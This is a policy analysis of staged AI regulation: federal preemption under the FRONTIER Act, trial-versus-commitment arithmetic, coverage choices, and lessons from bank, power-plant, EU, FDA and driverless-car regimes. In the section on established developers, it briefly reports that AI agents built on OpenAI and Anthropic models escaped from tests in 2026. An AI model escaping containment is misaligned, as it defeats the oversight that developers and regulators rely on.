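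Utah would have become another state to test rules for AI developers under HB 286, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that the tech industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would also preempt the core of Fiefia's bill, although the bill's protections for children could survive.

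### A floor or a ceiling

A federal law can set a ceiling, which displaces stricter state laws along with weaker ones, or a floor, which lets states go further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling in its three areas. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a floor instead, displacing only less protective state laws. It would also add audits for companies whose AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

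A federal floor would remove much of the risk of lock-in. If the federal scheme failed, states could add duties without waiting for Congress, and their regulators would have a reason to keep their staff. Supporters of a ceiling would reply that a floor gives developers almost none of the uniformity they were promised. California could still require one kind of audit and New York another, as long as both were stricter than the federal one.

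Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose a state required an audit every three months but let companies redact more of the published report, making its law stricter about checking but weaker on transparency. Congress could reduce such disputes by telling courts to compare each duty separately, so that the state's audit rule survived but its redaction rule did not.

Politics now favours federal standards that serve as a floor, which states can exceed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Rep. Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But a Republican president would still have to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In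 The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, which gives them a chance to reconsider its lack of a time limit.

### Whether to try a scheme first

A simple calculation shows when a trial is better than an immediate national commitment. Suppose a national scheme brings benefits of 100 a year if it works and loses 120 a year if it fails, perhaps because it has displaced state laws that would have prevented harm. Legislators think it has a 60 percent chance of working. In an average year, it is worth:

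0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

Committing for three years is therefore worth 36. The legislature could instead run the scheme at a tenth of the scale for one year, learn whether it works, and adopt it nationally for the other two years only if it does. The trial year is worth a tenth of 12, or 1.2, and there is a 60 percent chance of two good years worth 200:

1.2 + 0.6 × 200 ≈ 121

The trial gives up most of the first year's benefits but avoids two years of losses if the scheme is bad. Its advantage depends on what legislators learn from it.

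| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit for three years | 3 × 12 | 36 |
| Trial that reveals the answer | 1.2 + 0.6 × 200 | 121 |
| Trial that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time | 1.2 + 2 × (0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120) | 78 |
| Trial that teaches nothing | 1.2 + 2 × 12 | 25 |

In the third row, 0.48 is the chance that the scheme works and the trial shows it, and 0.08 is the chance that the scheme fails but looks successful. The trial in the last row is worse than committing immediately because legislators wait a year and then make the same decision with no better information.

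Confidence changes the answer. If p is the chance of success, committing for three years and running a fully informative trial are equally good when:

3 × (220p − 120) = 0.1 × (220p − 120) + 200p

By this calculation, committing at once is better only if p is above about 79 percent, or about 93 percent for a ten-year commitment. Few people could have been that confident about the 2025 moratorium, given how fast AI was changing.

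Urgency can also justify committing. Suppose dangerous models are about to appear, and a working scheme would be worth 500 in its first year. If the scheme has a 60 percent chance of success, committing at once would be worth 276, compared with 145 for the trial.

A legislature could also start at full scale and repeal the scheme after a year if it failed. If repeal were certain in that case, this option would be worth 12 + 120 = 132, slightly more than the trial. With no chance of repeal, it would be worth 36, the same as any other three-year commitment. The option beats the trial only if the chance of repeal is above about 89 percent, which lock-in makes unlikely. A floor is one way to get part of the benefit of repeal, because states could repair some of the damage even if Congress never repealed anything.

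Preemption is harder to test on a small scale than a duty, but Congress could begin with one subject. For example, it might preempt state rules on incident reporting and leave audits to the states until federal verifiers had shown they could audit well. Voluntary state schemes, such as California's new law on verifiers and Connecticut's pilot, could supply more evidence. They might survive even the ceiling in section 9, because it bars only obligations.

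A good trial of a scheme would give verifiers models with known flaws and count how many they found. A year without a catastrophe would not show that the scheme worked, since catastrophes are rare anyway. The trial would also have to last long enough for the verifiers to start work. Under the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, the licensing rules could take six months and the first licence another year. Developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, and the first report could take six months more. That adds up to three years, so if Congress restored the June draft's three-year limit, preemption could expire just as the first reports arrived. Starting the three years at the first verifier's report would give Congress something to judge, but preemption would then run indefinitely if no verifier ever got a licence, so the law would also need a fixed end date.

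## Choosing who is covered first

A legislature that wants to try a scheme on a small scale has to choose whom to cover first. It could start with new entrants (companies that begin operating after the regime takes effect), the largest developers, new models from any company, or one region.

The table compares these groups for one duty, a full safety review before each release. Suppose two of the invented regulator's ten developers are new entrants and three are much larger than the rest. As before, each developer releases four models a year, a review takes 48 person-weeks, and the regulator has 880 person-weeks available.

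| Who starts | Risk covered | Person-weeks needed | Effect on competition | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrants | Little at first | 384 | Favours established companies | How to run a review, on simpler cases |
| Largest developers | Probably most of it | 576 | Favours smaller rivals | What reviews find in complex companies |
| New models from any company | All models released after the start | 1,920 | Same rule for all, but a heavier burden on small companies | The most, if there are enough reviewers |
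| One region | Models offered there | Up to 1,920 | May delay releases in that region | How enforcement works, but little about safety |

Starting with a single region saves little work. Developers offer the same models everywhere, so a regional regulator would have to examine nearly as many models as a national one, usually with fewer staff. Starting with one region suits schemes tied to a place, such as the special compute zones that IFP proposed.

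Starting with the largest developers has the broadest support among people who write about frontier AI. For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development. Starting with new entrants is a less obvious choice, but there is a good case for it.

### The case for new entrants

A company that has not yet built its systems can design them to be easy to inspect. If a law requires developers to log each time someone opens a model's weights, an established developer may have to rebuild software that thousands of its employees use every day, while a new one can choose software that keeps the log. A new developer can also plan its first release around an eight-week review, before it has promised customers a date.

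New entrants also need things that the state controls. If a company cannot start without a licence, a permit or a supply of chips, officials can make monitoring a condition of entry. A company that objects to the conditions can decide not to enter before it has spent much. The threat to withhold a benefit is also strongest at this stage, because the company has not received any of it yet. Officials have less leverage over an established developer, which already has data centres and customers, as well as lawyers to protect them.

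Because developers come under the rule a few at a time, officials can learn from each one. A team might review one developer in the spring, find that half its questions were useless, and ask better ones of the next developer in the autumn. If ten developers came under the rule on the same day, the team would ask all of them the same useless questions.

New entrants also have no existing exemption to defend when the rule begins, and they can't argue in court that they invested in reliance on the old law. At first, only a few small companies will have built departments around the rule, so the legislature can still repeal it fairly easily if it works badly. If the legislature keeps it, coverage grows without another vote as entrants become established companies.

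### Why benefits and duties have opposite effects

These arguments apply to both benefits and duties, but the two affect competition differently. Receiving a benefit first helps a new entrant compete with established companies, while taking on a duty first makes it harder to compete because the entrant pays a cost that they avoid.

The cost would burden entrants more even if every company had to pay it. If reviews and security cost $20 million a year, they would take 40 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million in annual sales, but 0.1 percent at one with $20 billion. If only entrants had to pay, some would never start, and the regulator would have fewer cases to learn from.

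Giving benefits first has a different weakness. An established developer could set up a subsidiary and call it a new entrant. The law would therefore have to treat companies under common control as one company, as banking regulation already does.

Covering the largest developers first produces the same contrast. A duty that applies only to them gives smaller rivals a cost advantage, but a licence that only they hold may protect them from those rivals. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) raises this objection to licensing. Its author once chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and he found that licensing enriched the companies that held them. He also expected freely available models to escape an AI licensing scheme, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without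 permission. The comparison with radio is imperfect, because a developer below the threshold could operate without a licence. It would need one only once it had grown large enough to challenge the licence holders.

Two older regimes help test the case for covering new entrants first. British bank regulators gave new companies an early benefit under tight limits, while American clean-air rules put the heaviest duties on new power plants.

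### How new UK banks start under restrictions

Since 2013, a new British bank has been able to open in a restricted form, called mobilisation, while it finishes building its systems. Senior, Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *How banks are authorised in the UK*, describe this as an exchange. The bank accepts limits on its business, and in return it can tell investors, recruits and suppliers that it is definitely authorised. The Bank of England explains the process, which works roughly as follows:

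1. Before it is authorised, the company needs a complete business plan, a working board and enough capital for the restricted stage. It may have only an outline of its computer systems.
2. The regulators authorise the bank, cap its total deposits at £50,000 and give it a list of conditions for lifting the cap. Its capital requirement is usually lower than it will be later.
3. The bank has up to 12 months to hire staff and finish and test its systems. It sends the regulators progress reports and monthly board papers.
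4. At least three months before the time runs out, it applies to have the cap lifted and submits evidence that it has met each condition.
5. If it cannot finish in time or to the required standard, the regulators may remove its authorisation.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, keeps raising its expectations of a new bank after the cap is gone. The bank should normally have at least two independent directors when it begins full operation, at least three by its third year and a majority by its fifth. The PRA argues that it can expect less at first because a new bank can close in an orderly way with little or no effect on the financial system.

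The Herald reported that three of the first five banks authorised under the new approach chose this route. By 2019, banks spent an average of eight months on it, according to the New Bank Start-up Unit (2019), which the regulators run jointly.

The Bank of England's *New banks authorised since 2013* lists 40 new UK banks, 12 of which were no longer authorised on 1 November 2026. It does not give their reasons for leaving or identify the banks that started under restrictions (mobilisation), so the 30 percent exit rate cannot show whether starting that way affects the risk of failure.

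A bank that fails under the cap has at most £50,000 of deposits to repay, although investors have lost money in some cases. Bank North closed after it failed to raise the £30 million it needed for a full licence (Retail Banker International's *Bank North to wind down business*). Fiinu, which planned to offer overdrafts, lost its restricted licence for a similar reason, and its shares fell by 67 percent when it announced it was scaling back (Finextra's *Fiinu on the ropes as banking licence withdrawn*). Civilised Bank gave up its licence voluntarily, with the regulators' support, because it did not want to rush its development (Finextra's *Challenger bank gives up licence to focus on IT platform*).

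Even with the restricted stage, regulators still screened applicants. Between April 2013 and December 2020, they approved 54 applications and refused none, but applicants withdrew another 23, according to the Bank of England's *Decisions on applications to become a bank* (2021). Some of the weaker applicants probably withdrew when they realised they would not succeed.

### False evidence and a very large new bank

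The most troubling case is the Bank of London, which left the restricted stage before it had the capital it claimed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2026), the PRA agreed in January 2023 to lift the cap once the bank could prove that it had £38 million. The PRA asked for a bank statement, a share form and board minutes. A senior executive instead sent a statement of an account at the bank's lawyers, showing £20.5 million that the bank had not yet received. The executive also sent a similar statement for the parent company, showing a £10 million investment, and that statement turned out to be false. The PRA lifted the cap on 3 February, and the £20.5 million arrived on 28 February.

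The regulator had a clear condition, a specific list of evidence and only a few banks to watch, but it still relied on documents from the bank it was checking. It could have asked the bank holding the money to confirm the balance directly. AI regulators could make the same mistake with safety tests or compute figures, which are harder to confirm than a bank balance.

The PRA imposed the penalty three years later. It thought the failings warranted a £12 million fine but reduced it to £2 million because the bank and its parent could not afford more without serious hardship. New companies often have little money, so the power to withhold or withdraw their permission matters much more than the size of any fine.

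Revolut had the opposite problem, because it was too large for a restricted start. It had offered payments in Britain since 2015 and had 13 million customers there by the time it became a full bank, according to LBC's *Revolut launches UK bank after long-awaited all-clear from regulator*. The deposit cap would have allowed less than half a penny per customer. Revolut kept its existing business outside the new bank, which it tested on a small number of customers. It stayed in the restricted stage from July 2024 to March 2026, well beyond the usual 12 months. City AM's *Revolut lands full UK banking licence after four-year wait* links the delay to Revolut's size, since no larger company had ever entered mobilisation. An established AI developer would be just as poorly suited to a restricted start, because it could not shrink its business to fit a similar cap.

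A cap is also harder to design for AI. A bank's deposits roughly measure how much its customers could lose, but the number of people who use a model does not limit the harm it can do. One user might be enough for a cyberattack, and a thief who copied the weights could give them to everyone. A restricted start for a new AI developer would therefore have to limit the model's capabilities and access to its weights, as well as the number of customers. The company might, for example, serve 1,000 identified users from its own computers and publish no weights until inspectors had tested its security. The regulator should also be slower to assume that a developer's failure is harmless, because a bankrupt developer's model can still be sold or stolen, whereas a small bank's deposits go back to customers when it closes.

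### Old and new power plants

American regulators took the other approach with power plants. Rules that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones, a practice known as grandfathering. In *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a discussion of their book on the Act, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke trace the exemption to political compromise and argue that the exemption discouraged utilities from building new plants and updating old ones.

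When regulation requires expensive equipment in new plants but not in old ones, the old plants become more valuable and their owners wait longer to replace them. Nelson and two co-authors (1993) used data on 44 privately owned utilities from 1969 to 1983 to estimate that regulation had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by 3.29 years, or 24.6 percent. This implies an increase from about 13.4 years to 16.7.

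They found no statistically significant effect of the older equipment's extra age on sulphur dioxide emissions, and they estimated that emissions per unit of electricity would have been 34.6 percent higher with no regulation at all. Rules that apply only to new plants can therefore still be better than none. But a company can run an exempt boiler for more hours as well as for more years, so *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) also looked at how heavily utilities used their exempt coal boilers.

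A clause meant to stop abuse discouraged upgrades. A plant lost its exemption if its owner made "major modifications", because otherwise a utility could have rebuilt an old plant piece by piece and never faced the new rules. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that the risk of enforcement led owners to invest less in their plants, but no clear effect on how the plants operated.

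Grandfathering AI companies would probably cause similar trouble. Established developers would have a permanent cost advantage, and investors would have a reason to buy an exempt company instead of founding a new one. Grandfathering AI models is less dangerous, because leading developers are unlikely to keep selling last year's model just to avoid a $20 million review while their rivals sell something much better.

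If the law treated an exempt model as new after any major modification, a developer might delay an update that would make the model safer. The law could avoid this by letting developers fix security flaws and strengthen safeguards without losing the exemption, and by ending the exemption on a fixed date, as the EU does.

### If the greatest risks are with established developers

The main objection to starting with new entrants is that the danger may come from established developers instead. The AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most established developers. A scheme that covered only new entrants would not have applied to either company.

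Waiting for newcomers to replace them could take a long time. Suppose new entrants replace one in ten established developers each year. After five years, the share of companies under the rule would be:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent

The share of the risk covered would probably be lower, since the surviving companies would tend to be the strongest. But small newcomers may still be unsafe. The PRA warns that a new bank has untested risk controls and may be more likely to fail than an older one. A new AI developer could be just as inexperienced.

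One reply is to attach the duty to each new model, whoever makes it. This keeps some of the advantages of starting with new entrants, because developers can plan for the review before they finish a model and don't have to change models already in use. It also reaches established companies quickly, since at four releases a year, each of the ten developers in the example would normally come under the rule within a few months.

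The reply solves the coverage problem but brings back the shortage of reviewers, since 40 full reviews need more than twice the staff time available. The regulator could give full reviews to all 12 models from the three largest developers, which would take 576 person-weeks. The remaining 304 person-weeks would be enough for six more, chosen at random from the other 28 releases. Each of those 28 would have about a 21 percent chance of a full review, so a smaller developer could not count on being ignored.

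This is a better starting point for duties than new entrants alone, because it covers the companies that probably pose the most risk and can most easily afford to comply. New entrants are better candidates for early benefits, provided the state can limit what they do until it has checked them.

### Compute or company spending

A rule that begins with the largest developers needs a way to identify them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would identify them by characteristics of the company instead of the compute used to train its models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier.

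They argue that compute will become harder to define as training methods change. For example, a developer may use one model to write training data for another, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count the computation that produced the data. It would also have to decide how to treat failed runs that the developer restarts and models that keep learning after release. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

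Company spending is also a suitable basis for rules that apply to the whole company, which can cover risks that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the compute threshold.

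Company-based rules also make it less important to decide when a model is new. Under a model-based rule, officials have to say how much a developer can change a model before having to file another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in their models. A company would also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase the danger substantially. Officials would still have to judge which decisions met that standard, but a company could not avoid reporting by calling a new model an update.

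Using spending to decide who is covered also has weaknesses. A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries to avoid being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. It might be less obvious if a large technology company described part of its AI research as ordinary product development. Their definition also depends on whether the research aims at broad abilities comparable to a person's, which leaves much room for legal dispute.

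Ball and Ramakrishnan take the possibility of missing dangerous developers more seriously, and they admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If building a dangerous model became cheap, companies spending far less than $1 billion could do it. Compute thresholds have much the same problem, as earlier examples of small but capable models showed.

The two measures also need different inspectors, because an accountant can check a company's spending from its books but not its compute. Compute may be easier to check than spending when a foreign developer publishes its weights. Officials can estimate compute from the model and the developer's figure for training data, but they may never see the company's accounts.

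The law could instead cover any model that does well on tests for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A company that found none would stay outside the law, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself or make testing compulsory for companies that met some other threshold.

A legislature can use more than one measure. It could use spending to decide which companies must meet duties on security and management, and compute to decide which of their models need a full review. The FRONTIER Act's tiers already combine compute with company finances. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change a measure's threshold and to replace the measure when it stops working.

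### What staggered starts can show

A legislature that covers some companies before others also gets a chance to find out whether the rule works. Suppose five of the invented regulator's developers start this year and five start next year. Incidents in the first group rise from 10 to 12, which makes the rule look useless. But if incidents in the group still waiting rise from 10 to 18, something else was probably making AI more dangerous for everyone, and the rule may have held the increase down. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

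(12 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −6

The first group had six fewer incidents than it would have had if it had followed the same trend as the second. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount. That is doubtful if the first group contains the largest developers and the second the smallest, or if one group consists of new entrants. Choosing the order by lot makes a fair comparison more likely, but with only ten companies, chance can still produce very unequal groups.

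Chance also affects the number of incidents. Suppose each developer would have two serious incidents a year without the rule and one with it. Officials would expect ten in the uncovered group and five in the covered group, a difference of five. If incidents happen independently, the typical random variation in that difference is the square root of the total:

√(10 + 5) ≈ 3.9

The expected difference is only 1.3 times the random variation, and researchers usually look for a difference of about twice the variation. Even though the rule halves the number of incidents, a one-year comparison would have only about a one in four chance of showing a clear effect. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the regulator would have to keep the second group waiting for nearly five years. During that time, those companies would have more than 20 incidents that the rule would have prevented.

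A smaller first group makes the problem worse. If the regulator picks two of the ten developers by lot, there are 45 possible pairs. Even if starting early has no effect, there is a 1 in 45 chance that the two picked will have the best records of all ten. If only one developer starts first, that chance is 1 in 10, so even the best record of the ten could not pass the usual 1 in 20 test of statistical significance.

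Developers in the second group may also copy the first group's safety methods, hire its staff or start preparing before their own deadline. This is good for safety, but it makes the rule's effect harder to measure. American utilities may similarly have begun adjusting before the Clean Air Act passed in 1970, so the years just before it are a poor baseline for judging its effect.

If only the first group of developers has to report incidents, that group will appear to have more of them because officials hear about its incidents. Reporting should therefore begin for all developers at once, and the legislature can stagger the more expensive duties, such as outside reviews.

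Choosing models instead of companies would give the hypothetical regulator more to compare. It could pick two of each developer's four releases at random for a full review, then test all four the same way a few months later. Comparing models from the same developer would control for many differences between companies. But the regulator can complete only 18 of the 20 reviews this would require, and a developer would probably apply what it learned from one review to its other models.

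With ten companies, officials will learn more from the details of each case than from averages. In the first few months, they can find out how long a review takes, which documents companies cannot produce and which words in the law cause disputes. The PRA learned what a false proof of capital can look like from a single case, the Bank of London.

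## Setting the conditions for moving from one stage to the next

Officials who start with a few developers or a few duties need to decide when to add the rest. A law can leave that decision to a later vote, or it can set a stage condition, which is a stated test that must be met before the rollout widens, tightens, stops or lapses. The condition can be a date, proof that the regulator is ready, or evidence about the risk.

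### Dates, readiness and evidence

The table shows how the invented regulator's law might phrase each kind of condition for starting outside reviews of new models.

| Condition | Reviews begin | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date | On 1 January 2030 | The regulator has hired only half its reviewers by then |
| Readiness | When 40 qualified reviewers are in post | Nobody funds the posts, so reviews never begin |
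| Evidence | When someone uses a model to shut down a hospital or power grid | The harm has already happened |

A date is easy to plan around, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a regulator may not have trained enough reviewers by then. If the invented regulator had 20 reviewers in January 2030 instead of 40, it could complete 9 reviews a year instead of 18.

A readiness test prevents obligations from starting before the regulator is prepared, but it also rewards delay. Suppose reviews and security would cost each of the ten developers $20 million a year. Together they would save $200 million for every year the regulator stayed unready, while hiring the 20 missing reviewers would cost only about $6 million a year at $300,000 each. The industry would have a strong reason to lobby against funding those posts, and a government that wanted to please the industry could leave them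 empty without repealing anything.

Waiting for evidence of risk before moving to the next stage lets officials save their effort for real dangers, but the evidence may come too late. Even several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of five such years is about 90 percent if the annual risk is 2 percent, and about 98 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Near misses and test results arrive sooner, but a company may classify a near miss as a software bug if reporting it would bring new duties.

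### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union considered a readiness test for part of the AI Act but set dates instead. The Act's "high-risk" rules mostly concern uses of AI, not frontier models. They cover listed uses, such as hiring, education and border management, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the products.

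By late 2025 the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a new way to start them:

1. The Commission would check whether companies had standards, specifications or guidelines to help them comply.
2. It would confirm this in a formal decision.
3. The rules would begin six months after the decision for listed uses and 12 months after it for products.
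4. Without a decision, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

To bring the rules forward, the Commission would therefore have had to decide before June 2027 for listed uses and before August 2027 for products.

*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Council of member states' governments and the European Parliament both wanted fixed dates. They dropped the readiness test and kept the Commission's two latest dates. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

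This removed the chance of an early start, but the rules on listed uses will still begin in December 2027 even if the standards are missing, as they would have under the Commission's plan.

### Why lawmakers chose dates

Members of Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the Commission's plan, a company that sold hiring software might have had only six months' notice of its new duties, and job applicants would not have known when their protection began. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, summarises an opinion with a similar objection, that movable timelines could undermine legal certainty and affect the protection of fundamental rights.

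Businesses disagreed about whether the rules should start on fixed dates. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually adopted. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start to depend on standards and official guidance. Small firms may need standards more because they cannot easily pay lawyers to work out what a vague rule requires. Two telecommunications groups wanted the rules to start a full year after standards arrived.

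August 2026 was also a fixed date, which weakens the argument that fixed dates give companies certainty. Parliament approved the postponement only 47 days before the first rules were due to start. Companies that had counted on a delay avoided the early spending of those that had prepared on time. Niestadt cites a Commission estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. If standards are late again in 2027, companies will have reason to expect another postponement.

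Fixed dates also work better when the help companies need has its own deadlines. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union asks the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but the law also sets some specific deadlines. For example, by 2 September 2027 the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale. This gives companies three months' notice before the rules on listed uses begin, half of what the Commission originally planned.

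The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the law exempts designs already on the market. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could still be exempt in 2035. The extra 16 months give companies more time to prepare, but also more time to put exempt systems on the market.

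### Which countries were ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on sale, and notifying authorities, which approve the private bodies that certify some of those systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported in mid-September that the Commission had not yet published a list of the authorities, so there was no official count.

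At most six of the 27 states appear to have named both authorities on time. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine that had named both, but Italy, Slovenia and Finland did so through laws that took effect after the deadline. Another 12 states had named one authority or had plans to name them, and six had named neither. Germany, the largest member state, missed the deadline (Kroet, 2025), and its law was still going through parliament ten months later.

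The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, says instead that all member states complied with the duty to notify the Commission. Both accounts could be right if some governments sent the Commission the name of a body that had no legal powers yet. A readiness test would then have to check whether the authority had powers, staff and a budget, because a name alone would show very little.

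The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that does not name an authority. But the amending law cites delays in naming authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so governments that missed their deadline helped to delay the duties they were supposed to enforce. This rewarded delay much as a readiness test would have, although the EU never adopted one.

### Medicines approved before the proof

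Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious illnesses before proving that patients live longer or feel better. To get this accelerated approval, a company must show that the drug affects a substitute measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then runs a confirming study while it sells the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the study fails.

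Patients who would die waiting for full proof have the most to gain from the scheme. The AIDS epidemic prompted it, and in 2001 it gave patients access to the leukaemia drug imatinib before further studies confirmed that the drug worked.

But drug companies often finish their confirming studies late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the scheme began. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirming studies, and 35 of the 104 (34 percent) had at least one study past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, the government's two main health insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue studies.

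Finished studies do not always confirm a benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. Confirming studies had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them, or 43 percent. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved after a median of more than six years. The FDA had given full approval to the other 29, at least 9 of them without a proven clinical benefit.

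Removing a drug from the market can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large study found in 2019 that it did not work, but the company fought to keep it on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

Congress tightened the scheme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirming study to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The first change probably matters most, because once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry and patients are less willing to join a study in which they might get a placebo. A legislature that offers AI developers an early benefit could likewise require them to start the promised safety tests before they receive it.

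### Permits for driverless cars

California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for offering the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

On 10 August 2023, that commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire crews. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the state did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

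On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver.

The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, partly by initially not showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. As with the Bank of London's proof of capital, officials had relied on information from the company they were checking.

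Separate permits let the DMV move Cruise back one stage, to testing with a safety driver, without banning it or interrupting Waymo's service. The DMV took three weeks to act, whereas the FDA took about four years to remove Makena after the failed study. One reason is that Cruise could take its driverless cars off the road at once, much as a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But the scheme did not prevent the injury, and the DMV acted on evidence that came from that injury.

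### When a limited trial is worth running

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use an economic model to work out when a regulator should require a trial before general release. Their regulator first asks whether the expected benefit of one more user exceeds the expected harm:

u − I ≥ (N + χ) × E

Here u is the product's value to the user and I is the expected harm to the user. E is the expected harm that one person's use does to each member of society, and N is the number of people. χ is 1 if the developer suffers that harm like everyone else and 0 otherwise.

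If the benefit is at least as large as the harm, the regulator allows a full release. If not, it caps the number of users in the first period, which serves as a trial. It then repeats the calculation using the trial's results, and either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The best size for the trial depends on how valuable the information is compared with the harm the trial may cause.

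Suppose each user gains 10 a year, net of any harm to themselves. Other people lose either 4 or 24 a year per user, and the regulator thinks the lower figure has a 60 percent chance of being right. The expected harm to others is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12, so a full release has an expected net loss of 2 a year per user. Suppose also that a one-year trial on a tenth of the population would reveal the true figure. The table gives the expected value per member of the population over two years.

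| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, then withdraw if harmful | −2 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Trial on a tenth, then decide | −0.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The trial is best because it yields the same information as a full release at a tenth of the cost. If the developer could not withdraw the product, a full release would lose 2 each year, so the regulator should forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when release is irreversible, their two-stage rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid the product.

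The earlier comparison between a trial and a national commitment also favoured learning before expanding. The economists add a reason for the regulator to cap the number of users itself instead of charging developers for the harm they cause, which is that a cap works whatever the developer believes about the harm. If a developer in the example is sure the harm will be 4, it expects to pay only 4 in damages and would release the product to everyone at once. A tax set in advance at the regulator's estimate of 12 would stop that, but an optimistic developer could still run too large a trial. The regulator could correct the tax only if it knew what the developer believed, and the developer could save money by pretending to be pessimistic.

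The result depends on several assumptions. The model has only one developer, so there is no race with rivals. The developer is at least as optimistic as society, everyone sees the trial's results, and the regulator can enforce its limits. The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so it cannot measure what society loses if those beliefs are too pessimistic.

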